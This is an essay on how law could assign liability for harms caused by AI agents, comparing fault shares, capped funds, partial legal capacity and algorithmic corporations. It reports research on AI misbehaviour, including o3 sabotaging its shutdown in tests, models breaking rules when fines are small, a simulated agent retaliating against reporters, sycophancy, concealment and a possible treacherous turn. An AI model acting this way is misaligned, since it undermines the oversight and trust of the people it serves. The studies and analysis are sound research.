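The seller or the user would sue the system itself, and the money would have to come from assets or insurance held for it. A legislature would need to let software owe debts and appear in court through a representative. It would also have to address the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. If the AI agent's order is the user's own act, as the Act's drafters intended, the seller has a binding contract and no claim for lack of authority, which leaves only the user's claim for the $1,400. A statute requiring providers to refund any overspend would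 give the user the same amount without requiring the software to own anything.

### A percentage share of the fault

American juries often divide responsibility for an accident by percentages. A percentage rule for AI would add the system to the parties who share responsibility. The victim would sue the user, the provider and the system together, and each would pay its share from its own assets. The statutes on dividing fault would have to count the system as a person. The law would also have to define how a careful AI system behaves, because fault means falling short of a standard. California would probably have to amend its ban on arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously.

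Juries have no agreed method for choosing the percentages. One possible method comes from the philosophy of causation. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that defendants should be liable for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it. Kaiserman bases this on corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make people repair the losses they wrongfully cause.

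In one of Kaiserman's examples, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a crash. Suppose that, against the same background conditions, the drunkenness gives a 0.9 chance of a crash and the rainstorm a 0.2 chance. Each cause's contribution is its own chance divided by the total of the two. The drunkenness therefore contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82, and the rainstorm about 0.18. (The original article printed these two results the wrong way round, and *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) reversed them.)

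A court could apply the same calculation to $10,000 of harm caused by an AI agent. Suppose the user's reckless instruction created a 0.16 chance of the harm, the provider's failure to include an approval step a 0.40 chance, and the system's own choice of method a 0.24 chance. The total is 0.80, so the user's share is 20%, the provider's 50% and the system's 30%.

Some of these numbers would be easier to estimate for software than for a drunk driver. Nobody can repeat a crash, but if the provider has kept the same version of the model and the records of the task, an expert could run the task 1,000 times with an approval step and 1,000 times without one. The system's own share is much harder to test, because an expert can't remove the system and still have a task to run.

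Kaiserman's theory also gives less support to assigning the system a share of liability than one might infer from the percentages. The theory concerns wrongdoing, and a rainstorm does no wrong. If the driver owes only 82% of the loss, nobody pays the other 18%, so the injured person bears it. An AI system without legal duties is in the same position as the rainstorm. Assigning it 30% would reduce what the humans owe and leave that part of the loss unpaid.

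Giving the system duties would answer that objection but not the next one. Rain and drunkenness are independent of each other, while an AI system's bad choice usually results partly from how its provider trained it and what the provider allowed it to do. If a court treats the poor training and the resulting choice as separate causes, it counts the same failure twice and assigns part of it to the software. It would be more accurate to treat the bad choice as the way the poor training caused harm, and to assign that whole contribution to the provider. The argument for a separate share is stronger when the provider took every reasonable precaution and the system still did something harmful. But the provider is then not at fault, so the case is no longer about dividing a loss between wrongdoers.

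### How a $10,000 loss would fall

Percentages alone do not determine what the victim recovers. Suppose a court divides the $10,000 loss as above, assigning 20% to the user, 50% to the provider and 30% to the system. The system then owes $3,000 but holds only $1,000.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so if one cannot pay, the victim goes without that share. Under joint and several liability, often shortened to joint liability, each defendant owes the whole amount. The victim can collect all of it from any defendant who has the money, and that defendant can then ask the others to contribute. The table assumes that the user and provider can both pay, and that under joint liability they divide the system's shortfall in proportion to their own shares, two to five.

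| | Several liability, system holds $1,000 | Several liability, system holds nothing | Joint liability, system holds $1,000 | Joint liability, system holds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,571 | $2,857 |
| Provider pays | $5,000 | $5,000 | $6,429 | $7,143 |
| System pays | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Victim recovers | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If the law gave the system no share, the user and provider would divide the $10,000 in the same proportion and pay $2,857 and $7,143, as in the last column. Under joint liability, giving a share to a system with no assets therefore changes nobody's payment or recovery. Under several liability, the victim recovers $3,000 less, and the user and provider together pay $3,000 less.

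The rule on joint liability therefore matters more to the victim than the system's percentage does, and it varies by jurisdiction. English law generally makes each wrongdoer who contributes to the same damage liable for all of it. California does so for economic losses such as lost income, but not for pain and suffering. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for all the damage only if its share exceeds 50%. The provider in this example has exactly 50%, so it would owe $5,000. If the jury could not assign a share to the system, the provider's share would be about 71%, and it would owe the victim the full $10,000. A Texas provider would therefore have a strong reason to support a law that let juries assign fault to the software, even if the software had no money.

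Kaiserman's principle favours several liability, because a provider that had to cover the system's shortfall would pay for more than its own wrongdoing contributed to the harm. Several liability seems fair between two strangers who happen to injure the same person, but less so between a provider and its own product, since the provider decided how much money the system would have.

### A fund with a cap

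Roman law sometimes limited what a master owed for a slave's dealings. Slaves could not own property, but masters often let them run businesses with a fund called the peculium, which legally remained the master's. A trader who had dealt with the slave would sue the master. If the master had not authorised the deal, the master owed at most the value of the fund, plus any benefit the deal had brought to the master's other property. A master who had authorised the deal owed the full amount. So did a master who had put the slave in charge of a shop, if the deal was part of the shop's business.

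The cap therefore mattered most when someone acted on another's behalf without specific permission, which is also the situation that causes trouble with AI agents. Suppose the trip buyer puts $2,500 in an account for the AI agent, which then agrees to buy the $3,400 trip and pay later. Under a rule like the Roman one, the seller could claim the $2,500 and would lose the other $900. If the buyer took the trip anyway, they would also have to pay for the benefit. The cap would not apply if the buyer had told the agent to book that particular trip.

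If the system is treated as the buyer's tool, the buyer owes all $3,400, so the cap moves $900 of the loss from the buyer to the seller. That could be acceptable if sellers can check the balance before they accept an order. A hotel hurt by a false review has no chance to check, because it never agreed to deal with the system.

Roman law handled wrongs differently from contracts. If a slave committed a theft or damaged property, the master could pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. The second option would be nearly worthless with software, because a provider could give the hotel one copy of the AI agent and keep running all the others.

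A modern fund would also need to drop the Roman rule that let the master deduct whatever the slave owed him before anyone else was paid. Otherwise, a provider could lend the system its starting money and have first claim on that money. Under Roman law, a master who dishonestly emptied the fund did remain liable for what he had taken out.

Partial liability could take the form of a separate fund for an AI agent. The user or provider would remain the defendant, so the system would not need to become a legal person. A legislature would have to cap the defendant's liability, require the separate account, and set a minimum balance. American maritime law has had a similar cap since 1851. A shipowner who neither knew about nor contributed to the cause of an accident can often limit liability to the value of the ship and its freight after the voyage, with extra provision for deaths and injuries.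 That value may be close to nothing if the ship sinks, so an AI agent's fund should have a fixed minimum that does not depend on what is left after the accident.

The legal scholars Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor see a fund as a possible first step towards legal personality. In their scheme, users and owners who had kept to the contract and had not committed fraud would be liable only up to the resources they had set aside for the system. If courts regularly enforced the system's contracts against those resources alone, the system would already be close to having a legal position of its own.

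Lior would reject the cap. Lior considers comparisons of AI systems to slaves, animals and products, and argues that under each one, the human who controls the system has to pay for the harm. Capping liability at $1,000 for a possible $10,000 loss would weaken that person's reason to prevent accidents or insure against them.

### Partial legal capacity

In German law, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, is a status between that of a person and that of a thing. For example, an unborn child can inherit if it is later born alive, although it does not yet have the general capacity to hold rights. Gruber's *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects* describes such statuses as intermediate stages of legal capacity.

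Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, recommends a "halfway" status for AI, which would give a system only the legal capacities it needs for its function of serving someone else. It could make a contract for its user, for instance, but this would not entitle it to own a house. The debate generally focuses on granting legal personality. Schirmer cites the European Parliament, which asked in 2017 for rules on robots that might include making some of them "electronic persons".

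Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, also opposes full legal personhood for software, and would choose its status according to which of three risks it creates. Teubner would give limited legal personhood to software that makes decisions by itself under uncertainty. If a person and a program work so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions, the law could treat the two as an association. If many connected systems cause harm together, Teubner proposes a risk pool, which could pay victims who cannot show which system was responsible.

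Depending on which risk applies, the victim might sue the user, the association or the pool. Limited personhood would let a court treat the AI agent as having exceeded its authority, much as Chopra and White want to do without personhood. It would not by itself determine who pays, because a legislature could grant the capacity to act for someone separately from the capacity to pay for mistakes.

Under German law, a teenager can make a binding contract on an adult's behalf. If the teenager had no authority to do so, the German Civil Code generally does not make them compensate the seller, unless a parent or guardian had agreed to the teenager acting as an agent. If an AI system had the same status, the seller of the $3,400 trip would have no claim against the system. To make the system bear part of the loss, the law would have to impose a duty to pay and ensure that the system had a source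 of funds.

*Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) combines the German idea with the "bundle" theory, which treats legal personhood as a collection of separate rights and duties that the law can grant in different amounts. In a later paper, Mocanu compares the result to the Roman fund. The system could make contracts binding on the assets assigned to it, and people it harmed could sue it and collect from those assets. Its legal standard of care would depend on its technical certification, and it might need compulsory insurance.

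American courts may be less receptive. In a 2015 case about two chimpanzees, a New York judge wrote that there is "no 'in-between' position of personhood". Alexander and colleagues quote this remark to show how sharply the law separates persons from things. The obstacle is smaller than it sounds, because American law already gives different persons very different rights. A company, for example, can own land but can't marry or vote. A state legislature could create a legal person with only two or three capacities, although a court would probably not do so without a statute.

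### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts with a question that the other forms mostly leave open: what is "the system"? In its opening story, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper ones. Three months later, FBI agents explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs no longer exist, and the others all deny responsibility. A court that wanted to assign 30% of the fault to the system would not know which programs to name.

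Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links each act of an AI system to a human behind it, much as banks have to check who their customers are. "Thick" identity picks out a group of programs that pursues stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. They illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy whenever either gets her way, a court has to punish both.

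One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Like an ordinary company, it would be a legal person that could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would have to identify themselves when they registered it, but AI systems would run it. Its assets could include money, stock in a warehouse and the computing power on which its software runs.

The corporation would act through digital certificates. At the start, a managing AI system would receive a secret cryptographic key allowing it to do anything the corporation could legally do. It could then issue limited tokens to other programs. One token might let a program inspect network settings but not change them, while another might let a program spend up to $100. A public registry would hold the matching public keys, so a bank or seller could check a signature in a fraction of a second. The credential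 would not normally reveal the owner's name to the seller, but an investigator could use it to trace the owner. Every signed act would leave a record of which key or token had authorised it.

This would solve the problem of thin identity for any signed act. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop gradually, without anyone examining the software's goals. Whatever an AI system is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power. A managing system that gave its key to a program with different goals could lose both, so it would have reason to share wide powers only with programs it could rely on. Corporations that chose badly would run out of money and stop operating. The survivors would behave more and more like single agents, even if the programs inside them kept changing. This depends on AI systems responding to the loss of resources as Arbel and colleagues predict.

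The registry could also publish limits on authority, such as a maximum of $10,000 per transaction, a particular market or an end date. An order outside the limits would fail, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit. The rules on actual and apparent authority serve a similar purpose, but with a registry the seller would no longer have to guess what the principal had allowed.

Suppose the trip buyer owns an A-corp that holds $2,500. If the registry shows a $2,000 limit, the seller's system rejects the $3,400 order and nobody loses anything. If the buyer only typed the limit into a chat, and the AI agent signs the order with an unrestricted key, the corporation owes $3,400. It can't argue that the agent exceeded its authority, because the law would treat every signed act as the corporation's own. The scheme protects encoded limits, but not an instruction such as "nothing near the airport"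 that stays in the conversation.

The seller would sue the A-corp, whose $2,500 would leave $900 of the claim unpaid. Arbel and colleagues would normally give owners limited liability, so the buyer would lose the investment but owe nothing more. Courts could still "pierce the corporate veil" and make an owner pay personally if the owner had given the corporation too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it for fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongful act would also be liable, as would anyone who had carelessly built a harmful system. In the $10,000 example, the A-corp could take the system's place and hold its $1,000, while the user and provider would remain liable for their own fault. Arbel and colleagues would accept more liability for owners if this proved necessary in practice.

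The owner can also take money out. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner whose goals differ from the software's might collect all the assets as dividends and close the corporation. They suggest an owner might instead leave some money for the AI systems to use, as a kind of salary, if the corporation was doing well. Fraudulent transfer law may let creditors recover some payments an owner took to avoid a debt, but an owner who withdrew the profits every month, long before any harm occurred, would be much harder to pursue. Requiring the corporation to keep a minimum balance would protect victims better.

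Some of the legal groundwork exists. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which members can govern partly through software, as legal entities. Bayern similarly argues that an ordinary company could bind itself to follow a program's decisions, though his approach relies on existing company law and does not include a registry of keys. Arbel and colleagues think the states could extend their company registries or Congress could create a national one. They see no need for a blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, because websites already prove their identity with certificates.

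They do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to choose a registered one, and a money launderer would prefer an unregistered AI agent. They would eventually require AI agents that take economically significant actions to operate through registered A-corps, and require businesses to check the certificates. A business that failed to check might become jointly liable for the harm. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

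Without these duties, the scheme would not cover the bedbug review. The law would attribute an act to an A-corp only if the A-corp had signed it, so if an AI agent posted the review under an invented name and without a certificate, the hotel would have no corporation to sue. If the law required review sites to check certificates, the hotel might have a claim against the site for publishing an unsigned review. But the site would first have to recognise that the reviewer was software, which is difficult when the software writes like a human guest.

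## Whether making the system liable would change its behaviour

The hotel that lost $20,000 to a false review wants compensation, but some supporters of liability for AI systems also want to prevent the next false review. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI systems would behave better if the law could take away resources they need. Their argument has four premises:

1. Users and providers cannot foresee or prevent everything an advanced AI system does.
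2. Such a system pursues goals.
3. It will avoid an act if it expects the resulting sanction to set its goals back by more than the act advances them.
4. The law can aim the sanction at the system that did the act.

If all four are true, making the system liable prevents some harm that making people liable cannot. The argument does not require AI systems to be conscious or to feel fear. Arbel and colleagues use "goal" to mean only that a system behaves in ways that tend to bring about a particular result.

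### What users and providers cannot prevent

Arbel and colleagues argue that holding principals liable is not enough. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage when the law can punish only Wal-Mart. Punishing the company makes sense if a manager ordered the killings or ignored obvious warnings. Otherwise, Wal-Mart could have done little to prevent them, while the employee could have chosen not to kill.

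They think users of AI agents are often in Wal-Mart's position. Someone who asks a system to organise a poetry reading leaves it to choose the venue, invite the guests and deal with clashing schedules. Checking each decision would take up most of the time the user hoped to save.

Kolt doubts that people can keep up with such fast systems, and adds that some of the systems' work, such as business decisions for an online shop, is hard to judge. A second AI system could monitor the first, but it might have the same faults, and people might then trust both too much.

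However, a provider has tools that an employer lacks. It can run a model through 1,000 simulated tasks, erase its memory after each one and adjust its character before its first real task. Wal-Mart can't do that with a job applicant. The provider can also measure how often its system overspends and try to reduce that rate. Making someone liable can deter harm if they can reduce the rate, even if they couldn't have foreseen which customer's trip would go over budget.

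### Whether a penalty sets back the system's goals

Arbel and colleagues trace an AI system's goals to its training. Developers reward a model for following instructions and ethical guidelines, and for solving problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model generalises from these rewards, then receives instructions from the provider and the user. The resulting goals may not exactly match anyone's intentions. The article compares the model to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room but treats the bedroom as "fair game".

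A system can pursue goals without caring about money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money". They concluded that a legal penalty deters a robot only if someone builds the cost of the penalty into the algorithm.

Cheong and colleagues make a similar point in *Agents Aren't Agents* with the example of an estate agent whose client wants to describe a cracked house as well maintained. A human agent refuses for fear of losing their licence or being sued by the buyer. An AI system has no licence or savings to lose. If it refuses, it does so because its provider has given it rules against helping with fraud.

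Arbel and colleagues reply that a system can need money without caring about it for its own sake. If a system manages a warehouse, for example, a court judgment that takes away its stock or computing power interferes with whatever it is trying to do. They therefore expect penalties to work even on a system that nobody trained to respect the law, provided it learns about the penalty and can reason about the consequences.

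This reply is convincing for the warehouse but not for the $3,400 trip. If the AI agent's only goal was to book a trip by Friday, it achieved that goal when it paid, and a judgment eight months later can't change that. A human travel clerk still has rent to pay after finishing the booking, so the threat of a judgment could deter them. To deter an AI agent with one short task, someone would have to give it a longer-term goal, such as keeping its account in credit.

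Damages can deter even a system with long-term goals only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose the warehouse system could gain $1,000 by posting a false review of a competitor, with a 10% chance of having to pay $20,000 in damages. The expected cost is $2,000 (0.10 × $20,000), so a calculating system would not post the review. If the system's company holds only $5,000, the expected cost falls to $500 and the review becomes worthwhile. Damages have the same limit for people who have no money, but the threat of prison can still deter them. The nearest equivalent for an algorithmic corporation is dissolution, which would matter to a system with plans for the future.

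Making AI systems more sensitive to penalties could also backfire. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest when it worked for someone else. A travel assistant that had to pay for missed connections might refuse to book a tight one, even if the user knew the risk and wanted to get home sooner. A system that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. The algorithmic corporation does not fully avoid this problem, because a managing system that depends on the corporation's balance has a reason to protect that balance from the owner as well as from people with legal claims.

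Penalties also do nothing about mistakes the system does not detect. If it has confused Canadian and American dollars, its calculations will show no overspend to weigh against a fine. The threat of a fine might make it check prices more often, but this would help only if the checks could detect the error.

AI safety researchers raise a more serious worry, the "treacherous turn", in which a system obeys the law while it is weak and stops once it is powerful enough to ignore the courts. Arbel and colleagues respond that registered corporations would let the state see and confiscate the system's resources, and that the chance of lawful profit would make rebellion less attractive. They add that other AI-run corporations that benefited from trade would have a reason to help stop a rebellion. These measures may delay the danger, but sanctions would not deter a system that expected no one to be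 able to impose them.

### Copies and short-lived systems

Arbel and colleagues explain that AI systems are hard to punish because they can be copied. A system's goal may be that it helps the user itself, rather than a copy doing so. They compare this to a person whose goal is to climb Mount Kilimanjaro and who isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Or the system's goal may be only that some copy of it helps the user. Shutting down one copy frustrates the first goal but barely affects the second if thousands of other copies are still running. People can't yet read a system's goals from its weights, so a court would have trouble telling which goal a system has.

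Arbel and colleagues find some evidence that at least some models are concerned about their copies in tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In 79 of 100 initial runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut it down. It resisted less when the instruction to allow the shutdown referred to "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

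If that is right, taking money from one copy may deter it less than the amount suggests. The tests were about shutdown, not damages, so they are only indirect evidence. They also give a court little to rely on, because a few words in the instructions changed how the model behaved.

Many AI agents stop running long before a court could hear a case. An algorithmic corporation may still exist to pay damages, but it would then be liable much as an employer is, with software in the employer's place. This liability does not punish the program that caused the harm, and it deters only if the system managing the corporation lasts long enough to be affected by the loss.

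### Experiments with fines and sanctions

Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which readers can vary the legal incentives facing a language model, but their article reports no measurements from it. Two other teams published experimental results in 2026.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An employee wanted toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. Obeying the state regulation that covered the purchase meant buying from the certified supplier, for an extra $2,400. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what they told the model about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times.

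In one version, the company faced a $2,400 fine and an "unlikely" audit. In another, it faced a $7,200 fine and a "likely" audit. For their analysis, the researchers treated these as chances of 20% and 80%, which makes the expected fines $480 (0.20 × $2,400) and $5,760 (0.80 × $7,200). An assistant that compared only costs would therefore break the rule in the first version and obey it in the second.

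Google's Gemini 3 Flash came close to behaving like an assistant that only compares costs. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement, the model complied in 34% of runs with the small fine and 100% with the large one. But it also complied in every run when the prompt mentioned no fine, which would have given such an assistant no reason to comply. The small fine seems to have led the model to treat breaking the rule as something it could pay for, rather than as prohibited. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found the same effect in day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine.

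The table shows how often five of the models complied, as a percentage of runs. For the last two columns, the prompt said only that the state had enacted a regulation.

| Model | Stated as a requirement, no fine | Stated as a requirement, small fine | Stated as a fact, no fine | Stated as a fact, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
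| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |

With so few runs, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points, but several of the drops are much larger. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, complied every time the prompt stated the rule as a requirement, with or without the small fine. News of actual enforcement strongly affected some models. When the researchers added that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance in the last column rose from 8% to 92%. Adding an urgent deadline under the same conditions lowered every model's compliance to 9% or below.

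These results are evidence that penalties can influence software, since some models took a fine into account after reading about it. However, the fine fell on the company and not on the assistant, which had no money. If a system already responds to losses that its user or provider would bear, the law can influence it by making them liable. A separate penalty for the system would help mainly when the system does not respond to those losses.

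*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied a system closer to that description, a simulated town whose inhabitants, all driven by a Grok model, could punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings. In some runs, other agents could report a crime and the offender received a sanction. In one of the studies, a single agent whose prompt encouraged conflict committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them.

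The study used only one family of models, and its main offender was doing roughly what its prompt encouraged. The sanctions may not have interfered with that goal, which would be consistent with the theory of Arbel and colleagues. But then a court would need to know a system's goal to choose an effective penalty.

More certain proof may have deterred the other agents. With a shared, digitally signed record of every action, 92% of reports were proved, compared with 42% with witnesses alone. The town had fewer crimes with the record in four of five paired comparisons, but five comparisons are too few to be confident of the effect.

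Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested what happened when the organisation hosting the town cheated. The organisation's central record confirmed all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. AI providers usually control their systems' logs, so a court that relied on those logs alone could punish the wrong system. The shared record prevented this in the simulation. The three researchers helped design the technology behind the shared record, so they have an interest in that result, though they registered their studies in advance and published the data.

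### Penalties in training

In the purchasing experiment, the models read about a fine and reasoned about it, but their weights stayed the same. In training, rewards adjust the weights, so a model may behave differently afterwards without thinking about the reward. A developer could therefore discourage overspending by telling a system that it will lose money or by training it on tasks where overspending lowers its score.

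A court's award of damages does not by itself change an AI system's behaviour. The copy that booked the $3,400 trip may have stopped running months earlier, and the judgment does not alter the model's weights. The award can affect later behaviour only if someone tells later copies about it or retrains the model. Retraining is normally up to the provider, which has much more reason to do it if it must pay the damages.

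Arbel and colleagues suggest training AI systems as parts of algorithmic corporations, so that they learn how legal losses affect their goals. This might work, but systems can learn something other than what the trainer intended. In 2025 one version of ChatGPT became excessively flattering because its training had rewarded responses that pleased users. Similarly, a system that lost points whenever a simulated court caught it overspending might learn either to stay within budget or to conceal its overspending.

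### Legal duties without liability

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents without making them persons or giving them rights. Developers would design the systems to refuse illegal acts, even when a user orders them. The article contrasts such systems with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and willing to break the law. It focuses on high-stakes uses, especially in government, and on basic rules such as those of criminal and constitutional law. Older proposals would have translated statutes into computer code, but current models can read the law in ordinary language.

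Such a system would need no assets, because the duty would mainly set a standard for its design. The same standard would apply to every copy, so nobody would have to work out which copy to punish. The duty could also fill a gap in vicarious liability, which requires a tort. Software without legal duties can't commit one. If an AI agent had a duty not to defame people, a court could find that the false hotel review breached that duty and then decide whether the user or provider should pay.

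The proposal relies on developers being able to build systems that reliably obey the law, and recent tests suggest this is difficult. In the main part of the purchasing experiment, the twelve models' overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether AI agents broke European Union law while handling harmless requests, and found that current training methods fall short of the legal reliability such agents need. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to put completing the task ahead of legal limits.

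Clear instructions can help some models more than others. Okamoto and colleagues added a rule that the assistant must obey the law whatever the user asked. When employees pressed for an exception, the rule raised Grok's compliance by an average of 76 percentage points, but GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7.

Obeying the law in this sense also would not keep an AI agent within its authority. Buying a $3,400 trip is not a crime, so a system that followed every criminal statute could still ignore the user's $2,000 limit. The duties would have to include an agent's ordinary duty to follow lawful instructions.

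### Technical limits as an alternative

Desai and Riedl think that software interfaces and training can restrain AI agents better than penalties. They are probably right about spending limits, since a prepaid card caps what the system can spend whether or not the threat of a lawsuit affects its behaviour.

Results from the simulated town support this view. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues set the shared software to block every crime before it took effect, the agents evidently kept trying, but the software stopped 341 attempts across 18 runs and no crimes occurred.

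Restraints built into a model through training are less dependable. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which attackers got past twelve defences against manipulation, most of them more than 90% of the time. Restrictions outside the model can give stronger guarantees, but they may make the agent less useful. In one test, an agent using CaMeL, a design that stops untrusted text from changing an agent's actions, completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for one without it.

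Software also can't reliably enforce every rule. For example, it can't always tell whether a hotel review is false. Asking the user to approve each review would not help if the user shared the system's mistake or clicked "yes" without reading.

### Whether liability on providers would do the same job

Suppose a provider's AI agent overspends by $1,400 on each of 10,000 trips a year. If the provider has to refund the excess, it pays $14 million. It would then gain by spending $5 million on a price check that prevented half of the overspends, because refunds would fall by $7 million. The provider can add the check to every copy of the agent at once, and nobody needs to find out what any copy was trying to achieve.

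Cheong and colleagues warn in *Agents Aren't Agents* that liability will not automatically produce safer systems. A provider might respond by destroying its logs or by splitting the system between companies and countries so that responsibility is harder to trace. Courts could reduce the benefit of destroying logs by presuming that the missing logs would have counted against the provider, as Yao suggests. Splitting the system is harder to prevent, but making the software liable would not prevent it either.

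Even a well-meaning provider may not know how to fix the problem. In the article's hypothetical example, a literary agency's AI agent defames rival authors while promoting a client's book. The agency invests in monitoring, but some false claims still get through because researchers do not understand language models well enough to prevent them all. Fining the software would not give them that understanding. Cheong and colleagues would still make providers fully responsible for what their AI agents do.

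The kind of liability also matters because strict liability, unlike negligence law, would give even a careful provider a reason to reduce the remaining harm, as with the mall's patrol robot. Without giving the software anything to lose, it would therefore cover much of the harm that worries Arbel and colleagues, where no person could reasonably have prevented a particular act.

The case for making the system liable is stronger when there is no provider to sue, or when an AI system runs a business for years with its own working capital and little human supervision. Such a system could learn the law, take it into account when planning, and lose resources it needed for later work. The AI agent that booked the $3,400 trip had already finished its only job, so it had no later work for such a loss to affect.

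## Whether a liable system would compensate victims or shield the people behind it

Making an AI agent liable could help the people it harmed even if the threat of liability never changed what it did. The hotel that lost $20,000 to a false review could collect from an account in the software's name. But someone would have to fund the account, and the hotel would be worse off if the account reduced what the hotel could claim from the user or the provider.

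### Harm that is nobody's fault

Tort law usually makes someone compensate a victim only if that person was careless, sold a defective product or employed the wrongdoer. If an AI system causes harm even though its user gave sensible instructions and its provider designed and tested it properly, none of those grounds applies, and the victim bears the loss despite having done nothing wrong. Some supporters of system liability conclude that the system should pay at least part of it.

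Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* describes a driverless car whose designers programmed it to avoid hitting people at all costs. When a pedestrian, Mrs. Arnold, darts into the road, the car could swerve into a brick wall, which it is strong enough to survive, or brake hard and risk a collision with the car behind. Instead, it brakes gently, which protects its passengers, and injures Arnold.

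Arnold would struggle to win a product liability claim. The car's mechanical parts all worked, so it had no manufacturing defect. Some courts ask how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be, but ordinary consumers have no settled expectations about a choice like this one. In other courts, he would probably have to prove that a better design was available. He would need expensive experts to do that, and the jury might still think the car had made a sensible choice.

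Vladeck concedes that there may be no such cases, because courts can infer a defect from a pattern of failures. Toyota received more than 60,000 complaints about cars that accelerated by themselves. Engineers never isolated the cause, but an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in one case, and Toyota settled the owners' economic-loss claims for $1.3 billion.

The same reasoning applies to many failures of AI agents. If a shopping agent exceeds its users' limits on one purchase in ten, the provider can hardly call the next overspend inexplicable. The argument from the gap is stronger for a strange, isolated act, which the bedbug review might be if nothing like it had happened before. Even then, a provider that runs 50 million tasks a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident, should expect about 50 accidents. It can budget for that total without being able to predict which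 customers will be involved.

Part of the gap comes from the limit on claims for purely financial losses, not from fault. That limit would protect the software just as it protects a human defendant, so adding the software as a defendant wouldn't help a hotel with 40 fake bookings. A legislature would have to create a claim for that loss, whoever the defendant was.

### Strict liability, insurance and compensation funds

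Vladeck mentions suing the car only as an alternative. *Machines Without Principals* mainly proposes strict liability for the companies that created the car when nobody can fairly trace the accident to a defect. These companies can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices, while Arnold can't. The rule would also save the cost of arguing about fault, and Vladeck thinks a predictable rule would be better for innovation than an unpredictable one. Courts couldn't justify the rule by calling driverless cars unusually dangerous, since the cars should be safer than human drivers. It would be closer to insurance that a court orders the companies to provide.

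Spreading a large loss across many users can make it almost unnoticeable to each of them. Suppose a provider has a million users, and its AI agents cause 100 losses of $20,000 each in a year. The total is $2 million, or $2 per user. A small hotel might close after losing $20,000, but few users would cancel a subscription because it cost $2 more a year.

Deciding which company should pay is harder. A car's manufacturer can include expected claims in the price, but the fault may lie in sensors or code from another company. Vladeck would adapt a doctrine called common enterprise liability to make all the companies that worked together on the car jointly liable to the victim. For an AI agent, these might include the company that trained the model, the one that built the booking product and the one that hosts it. The hotel could collect from any of them without proving where the failure began.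 A small supplier that earned $500 from a calendar tool could then face a $20,000 claim, so the companies would need to agree in advance on how to divide such losses.

Compulsory insurance helps victims even when the provider is bankrupt and strict liability is no use to them. Britain already has a version for cars that doesn't make the car a legal person. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and may then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to show that the person in the driver's seat was careless.

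British motor insurers also fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraceable drivers. AI providers could fund a similar body. It might compensate a guesthouse that received a fake booking from an AI agent that investigators couldn't connect to anyone. Giving that agent legal personality would not help the guesthouse, because the guesthouse would still have to find the agent, and the agent would still need money to pay the claim.

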